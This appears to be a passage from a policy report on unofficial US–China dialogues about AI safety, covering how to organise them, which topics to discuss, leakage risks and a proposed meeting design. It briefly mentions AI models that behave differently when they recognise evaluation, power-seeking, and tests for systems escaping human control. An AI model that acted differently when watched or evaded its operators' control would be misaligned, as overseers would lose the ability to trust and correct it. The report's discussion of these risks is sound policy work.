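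The sample was not random either. Kimmel found the former officials through his own professional contacts and the Track II participants through contacts and referrals. People who know one another may hold similar views. The poll also included no group of Chinese officials, whose consent any agreement would need.

The gap between the groups is still plausible. People who believe dialogue is useful are more likely to take part in it, and the former officials had seen official talks fail. But that experience could make the former officials too pessimistic about a new subject, especially if the Track II participants know of Chinese interests that officials have not yet discussed. The poll can't show which group is the better judge.

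A simpler explanation for the high nuclear risk score is that Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement on nuclear risk, so respondents knew one was possible. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking both groups to forecast specific official steps before a summit and then checking who was right. Repeating this over several summits would also show whether participating in Track II helps people predict what governments will accept.

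### Talking for delay or image

Some American critics doubt that official talks are meant to achieve much. According to Kimmel, they argue that Beijing has little reason to concede anything in direct talks, because long negotiations preserve a status quo that often suits it. He adds that both governments may want to talk without acting. A dialogue can fill a gap in a summit announcement, make a government look responsible, or postpone binding rules.

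The history of US–China agreements gives this view some support. In 2015 the two governments promised not to support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise depended on a government's intent, which neither trusted the other to judge. China has also suspended dialogues during political disputes. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. According to War on the Rocks, Beijing rarely uses such links in a crisis, although Washington and Moscow used theirs dozens of times.

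Some people in China have similar suspicions about the United States. According to Kimmel, Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. In Shenzhen, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), and a day later he announced joint guardrails with Xi.

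Kimmel accepts many of the critics' points but not their conclusion. He argues that some risks threaten both countries, and that the governments can discuss those risks while leaving chip disputes to their economic negotiators. That separation will be harder to maintain now that the economic negotiators also run the AI dialogue.

The incident channel is a fairly direct test of whether the talks are serious. If the governments want it to work, they can be expected to name the people who will answer, define which incidents to report, run drills, and use it when something goes wrong. If they mainly want delay or a better image, they can still agree to create the channel and keep announcing further discussions without taking any of these steps.

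A government can also tolerate unofficial dialogues without listening to them. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology, told KPBS that several unofficial AI discussions she attended in China in the summer of 2026 were "very substantive". Yet some Track II participants found the Trump administration less engaged with their work than its predecessors. The administration had not cut itself off from such dialogues, since Bessent gave his November speech to the National Committee, which runs them.

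If those participants are right, the official talks resumed while Washington was paying less attention to unofficial ones. The unofficial talks could still have had influence, because officials may have been using ideas they had heard years earlier, or Chinese officials may have been listening more closely than American ones. But Washington's reduced attention makes Track II a less likely explanation for the steps of 2026 than for the statement of 2024, when the White House included at least one official who had deliberately used unofficial talks to prepare official ones.

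## What changes when the subject is advanced AI

Guest and colleagues made the fullest attempt to apply the literature on unofficial diplomacy to AI safety. They published it in October 2023 through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), for people who organise, fund or facilitate dialogues. They had in mind meetings where mostly technical experts from the United States, China and perhaps other countries discuss how a very capable AI system might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

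Much of their advice would suit any well-run dialogue. But AI creates four difficulties that the older handbooks hardly cover: companies hold much of the knowledge, technical conversation can leak, critics can accuse participants of helping a rival, and the technology changes between meetings.

### What the 2023 advice rests on

Guest and colleagues looked for past meetings at which people from different countries, preferably rivals, had tried to reduce the risks of a powerful technology. They chose Pugwash, Asilomar and a series of AI ethics workshops that has brought together participants from Eastern and Western countries since 2019. None is a close match. By their count, only 12 of the 139 people at Asilomar came from countries that were not American allies, and the ethics workshops did not focus on catastrophes. They also drew on the handbooks by Jones and by Burgess and Burgess, which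 they warned mainly concern violent conflict, and on their own work in AI governance, which had given them little experience of safety dialogues.

They advise organisers to find donors whom neither side considers partisan, invite people with varied opinions of the other country, and meet somewhere neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland. The facilitator should encourage participants to investigate questions together instead of negotiating, and can pass a deadlocked question to a smaller group. Participants should also know that each of them has little influence over their own employer. Otherwise they may feel betrayed when a company does the opposite of what its employee recommended.

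History supports the advice on donors, since Cyrus Eaton's money damaged Pugwash's reputation in Washington. It also supports spending time on technical questions. Cold War scientists were most useful when they could measure something, and Asilomar's main organiser thought technical discussions kept the scientists there engaged. The case for glossaries comes from nuclear security, where a shared glossary seems to have helped American and Chinese specialists, and from the military-AI talks in Thailand.

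Other advice has less evidence behind it. Most organisers favour confidentiality, but nobody has compared confidential AI dialogues with open ones. Guest and colleagues also suggest not discussing military uses of AI, because people tend to think about national security as a contest. Yet the Brookings–Tsinghua teams and the Thailand group discussed weapons for years and made some progress. It may be better to hold separate dialogues on military AI and on loss of control, since the two topics need different experts.

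### Companies hold much of the knowledge

During the Cold War, a scientist who persuaded the right official had reached the people who controlled the weapons. But private companies build the most advanced AI systems, and governments may not understand these systems well enough to judge a proposal. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (mid-2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who know most about testing AI models often lack the power to make decisions, while the agencies with that power lack the specialised skill. Small teams inside the leading companies have the deepest expertise.

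The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience testing advanced models than any other part of the American government, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily and it can't stop them releasing a model. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions that appeared in February 2025. It doesn't test models itself, although several of its members do. An organiser who invites one representative from each will therefore not get people with equivalent knowledge or authority.

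If a dialogue recommended a test for models that behave differently when they recognise that they are being evaluated, officials could require it, but they would need company staff to tell them whether it works on current systems and how much it costs. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested this behaviour as a subject for technical exchanges, according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily.

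Each delegation should include someone from a company's safety team and someone who advises the office that could act on the group's findings. The group should also send some recommendations directly to companies, which can adopt a safety practice without waiting for a law. Existing dialogues, including the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), have rarely included company staff from both countries.

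Companies may use their knowledge to steer the group away from costly rules, so their staff should advise on what is practical without having a veto, and the companies should not pay for the dialogue. They may also refuse to send anyone for fear of losing secrets.

One American project shows that a company can share a safety method without giving away its model. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting for their potential to help spread nuclear weapons. The agency and the company also developed software that detects dangerous requests about nuclear technology, and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body. But Anthropic and the agency are in the same country, so they could rely on security clearances and a common legal system, which a US–China dialogue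 doesn't have.

### What participants can discuss without leaking

Capability diffusion, the leaking of knowledge about how to build more powerful AI systems, can happen in a safety dialogue because the same technique may make a system both safer and more useful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to control but also a better product. A researcher who explains how her team got a model to follow safety instructions may also be teaching a competitor how to make models follow instructions in general.

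Guest and colleagues give three reasons to worry about this. Employers may keep their staff away, faster progress may leave less time to prepare for dangerous systems, and a larger number of capable developers would find it harder to agree on precautions. Guest and colleagues still think the extra risk from a dialogue is small, because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference, and those who think sharing is wrong will probably be careful in a meeting with a rival.

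This argument is convincing for academics, who publish most of what they know. It is weaker for company staff, whose most valuable knowledge is often unpublished and who may reveal some of it while answering a good question. Guest and colleagues suggest leaving out researchers who work on the most advanced systems unless the dialogue especially needs them. But a dialogue that follows this advice too strictly will lose the people who know whether its proposals would work. A reasonable compromise is to invite people who test models for safety but not those who design their training.

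In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) warn that participants may also reveal how capable a country's or company's systems are, even if they don't explain how to build them. If an employee merely mentions that her company has started checking whether its model could help design a pathogen, listeners may conclude that the model is close to being able to. They may also be wrong, and report an exaggerated threat to their government.

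Guest and Williams consider a topic lower-risk if people can discuss it without revealing unpublished technical details or unpublished information about what AI systems can do. Their list includes:

- lessons from national regulation and from company practices such as outside audits;
- which risks need international rules, and what "red lines" AI systems should never cross;
- how to keep dangerous AI away from reckless or malicious users while sharing the benefits;
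- how accidents and misuse might happen, based on published research;
- research on how AI systems can interact safely, how to stop them from seeking power, and how to detect abnormal behaviour;
- how to test whether a system could escape human control.

A harmless discussion of these topics can become risky as people add detail. Companies can discuss audits in general terms, or the need to protect the files that contain a trained model, with little risk. But a description of how one company audits its model may reveal how it built the model, and a description of its defences could help a thief.

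The last topic on the list needs particular care. Testers often try to bring out a dangerous ability to see how strong it is, so explaining how to test a model for knowledge of biological weapons may also reveal how to extract that knowledge. Guest and Williams think it is safer to share tests of whether a model can escape control, since a rival has little use for a system that disobeys its own operators. But they acknowledge that methods for testing whether AI can act independently could help people build better AI agents.

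A dialogue can also increase the danger without leaking anything. Guest and colleagues have repeatedly seen people respond to warnings about powerful AI by becoming more interested in building it. The evidence is only anecdotal, but it is a good reason for facilitators to step in when a discussion of risks turns into one about who is ahead.

### Comparing possible topics

A low-risk topic is useful only if both countries care about it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars. They coded 430 passages and rated how closely the two countries agreed on each subject.

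Agreement was strong on making AI systems reliable, telling users how those systems work, using AI to improve safety, and consulting people outside government. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, safety evaluations and model registration, and weak on privacy and legal liability.

Similar words sometimes referred to different concerns. A Chinese safety test put information about hazardous chemicals in the same category of forbidden content as gambling and pornography. An American executive order addressed how much AI would add to the help a weapon-maker could already get elsewhere. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing crude questions and still give an expert useful help. Participants in a dialogue could usefully spend a meeting on this difference.

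The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and President Trump has since rescinded the executive order that featured most heavily in the American ones. Agreement about dangerous capabilities has probably grown on the Chinese side. According to Asia Society, a Chinese framework of September 2025 explicitly covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Documents also show what institutions want to be seen supporting, which may differ from what they would discuss with a rival.

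In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) focused on the dangers of working together: joint research might advance AI in general, help a rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared protocols and ways to verify claims about AI than on shared infrastructure or evaluations.

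Verification can work with limited information. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each knew how much the others could see. Researchers could look for a way to prove how much computing power a company used to train a model without revealing the model. The method could still leak information if inspectors entered a data centre and saw its security systems. A partner could also hide a flaw in the method that would let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

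Both papers are useful guides, but neither measures how much a real dialogue leaked or achieved. Saad Siddiqui, a lead author of both, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and so has an interest in finding subjects suitable for dialogue. The ratings below are judgements based on the two papers, the advice of Guest and Williams, and later events.

| Topic | Shared interest | Leakage risk | Most suitable setting |
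|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions and forms for reporting AI incidents | High, since both governments have agreed to set up an incident channel | Low if reports describe the harm and leave out the model's design | Unofficial dialogue, then officials |
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Unclear among officials, high among safety researchers | Low to moderate, depending on access to hardware | Unofficial technical group |
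| Tests for loss of control | Moderate and probably growing | Moderate, since some methods could improve AI agents | Unofficial dialogue with company testers |
| Reliability of commercial products | High | Low | Standards bodies |
| Labels for AI-generated content | Moderate | Low | Industry groups |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Moderate and probably growing | Low for general safeguards, high for test methods | Officials, with unofficial work on safeguards |
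| AI-assisted hacking | High for attacks by criminals, low for the governments' own activities | High | Officials |
| Shared computing centres | Unclear | High, and partners could misuse the equipment | None until verification improves |

Incident reporting is the best place to start because officials already want an incident channel. According to China Daily, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes beginning with limited exchanges, including discussions of incidents that are already public. Participants could discuss what each government would have needed to know in the first hour of one such incident without sharing company secrets.

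### Accusations of helping a rival

An American who meets Chinese AI researchers may face the same suspicion that scientists who attended Pugwash did, and Chinese participants may face worse. Guest and colleagues warn that an accusation could damage both the participant's career and the influence of AI safety researchers generally. They recommend that participants make clear they speak only for themselves and avoid wider questions about US-China relations. They also favour inviting some sceptics of the other side, so that critics can't easily dismiss the group as naive.

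A harmless association can become awkward later. The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the IDAIS meeting of March 2024, and a year later the US government put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. Company ties can also be a liability. According to Asia Society, the White House forced out Collin Burns, the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, after four days in April 2026 because he had worked for Anthropic. His removal shows how quickly a technical expert can lose a government post, though it had nothing to do with a dialogue with China.

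Guest and colleagues suggest publishing only the names of participants who would benefit from publicity. They don't think organisers could or should hide the guest list from governments. An organiser could go further and publish the dialogue's purpose, donors and rules from the start, because a meeting that looks secret is easier to portray as disloyal when a journalist discovers it. Organisers should also check each institution against sanctions and export-control lists before sending invitations.

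What participants ask of each other also matters. Chinese researchers have argued that they can't properly assess a system's safety without access to it, and Asia Society notes that people in Washington can easily see this as an attempt to get American technology. Participants could avoid this problem by agreeing on a test that each side runs on its own systems. They could first try it on models that are already public, so that the results wouldn't reveal any hidden capability. Neither side could be sure that the other had reported its results honestly, which is another reason to work on verification.

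### A subject that changes between meetings

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task AI systems can handle, measured by how long the work would take a skilled person, was doubling about every four months. If a group meets six times at six-month intervals, its first and last meetings are 30 months apart, or 7.5 doublings. At that rate, systems that could handle a one-hour task at the first meeting would handle one of about 181 hours, or four and a half working weeks, at the last. If the six meetings were two months apart, they would span 10 months, or 2.5 doublings, and the one-hour task would grow to just under six hours.

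This assumes the trend holds, which nobody can guarantee, and task length doesn't measure danger directly. If doubling took eight months instead, task length would grow about 13-fold over the slower schedule and 2.4-fold over the faster one. Even at that rate, a group that meets every six months would end up discussing very different systems from those it started with.

The Brookings–Tsinghua and IDAIS meetings have been closer to the slow schedule, while the competition between the United States and China has kept changing. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by China Daily, the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15 per cent early in 2026, about 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after a release in September. American participants who had assumed a comfortable lead at a winter meeting would have needed to reconsider by the autumn.

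Meeting more often leaves participants less time to brief people at home and to see whether the others have kept their word. Two months between meetings may still be enough, since the Inter-Tajik Dialogue's first six meetings were about 10 weeks apart on average and led to a joint text. AI experts could meet in person every four months and online in between. Nobody has tested whether online meetings build the same trust, so the group should save its most sensitive discussions for the in-person meetings.

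The group should also separate the slow-changing parts of its work from the fast-changing ones. It might agree that developers must delay the release of a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, and put the details of how to test for that ability in an annex that it updates at every meeting. A rule about what a system can do will probably last longer than one about how much computing power its developer used, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware.

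Some events leave less than two months for a response. The American executive order of June 2026 encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days to test an advanced model before its release. To comment on such a test, a dialogue needs a few members who can talk at short notice.

### Two countries or many

Guest and colleagues lean towards inviting several countries, even when the main purpose is to improve relations between the United States and China. Other countries have AI experts and regulators of their own, and may reject proposals that two great powers have written without them. Guest and colleagues also hope that a wider group would make the meeting feel less like a contest. This is plausible, but they offer no study that compares two-country meetings with larger ones.

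Adding countries makes agreement harder and can upset the balance between China and the United States. Apart from those two, the ten countries that produce the most AI research are all clear American allies except India. An organiser who simply invites the best-known researchers may therefore leave the Chinese delegation outnumbered by researchers from the United States and its allies. With more delegations, a careless remark also reaches more governments.

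Some subjects are awkward to discuss in a large group. Washington and Beijing may both want to keep dangerous AI from spreading, but countries without advanced AI could see this as an attempt to protect a monopoly. China's Global AI Governance Initiative says every country should have an equal right to develop and use AI, so Chinese participants may be reluctant to discuss restrictions in front of the countries the initiative is meant to attract. A group of only Americans and Chinese could talk more easily, but its proposals would have less legitimacy in other countries.

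The best compromise is a multi-country dialogue with a small US–China working group inside it. The working group can handle questions that concern only those two countries, such as what to report through their incident channel, and the full group can discuss rules that other countries would also have to follow. The working group should tell the other participants which subjects it is discussing, or they will suspect that the real decisions are being made without them.

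### A design for a multi-country dialogue

An organiser could start with 20 people, with seven from American institutions, seven from Chinese ones and six from elsewhere. If no more than three of those six come from American allies, the United States and its allies won't have a majority. In the table, "evidence" means a study or documented cases support the choice, "practice" means experienced organisers use or recommend it, and "judgement" means it rests on untested reasoning.

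| Choice | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bring most of the same people back each time | Evidence, though weak | The Inter-Tajik group learned to work together, but nobody compared it with a changing group |
| Start with technical questions whose answers people can check | Evidence | Cold War scientists had their clearest influence where they could measure something |
| Make one person in each delegation responsible for briefing particular officials and companies | Evidence | Çuhadar and Dayton concluded that recruiting influential people was not enough |
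| Use several donors from more than one country, and no AI companies | Practice | A distrusted donor can discredit the whole group |
| Meet in Singapore or Switzerland | Practice | Both have fairly good relations with Washington and Beijing |
| Follow the Chatham House Rule | Practice | People can explore an idea without having it attributed to them |
| Write a glossary and private memos before any signed statement | Practice | The group can correct them more easily |
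| Split the 20 places seven, seven and six | Judgement | Neither the United States nor China can dominate by numbers |
| Include company safety staff from both countries, without a veto | Judgement | They know what is practical, but have commercial interests |
| Give US–China questions to a small working group | Judgement | Two delegations can settle details faster than many |
| Hold six meetings over 10 months, half of them online | Judgement | The technology may change too much between less frequent meetings |
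| Begin with incident reporting, then verification and tests for loss of control | Judgement | Interest is high among officials or researchers, and participants can limit leaks |
| Ban unpublished details about how systems work or what they can do | Judgement | Employers are more likely to let their staff attend |
| Publish the purpose, donors and rules, and names only with consent | Judgement | Openness makes accusations of secrecy less convincing |

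Before the first meeting, the organiser should tell officials in Washington and Beijing about the plan. Chan thinks a "green light from the top" matters in China. He was talking about official dialogue, but Chinese participants in an unofficial one probably need some assurance too. The group could use its first two meetings to agree on rules and define an AI incident, then rehearse responding to an invented one at the third. Delegations would brief their governments and companies on what went wrong. After the sixth meeting, someone from outside the group should ask those officials and companies whether they have used any of its work. If none have, the organiser should change the topic, the members or the people they brief before asking donors for another year of funding.
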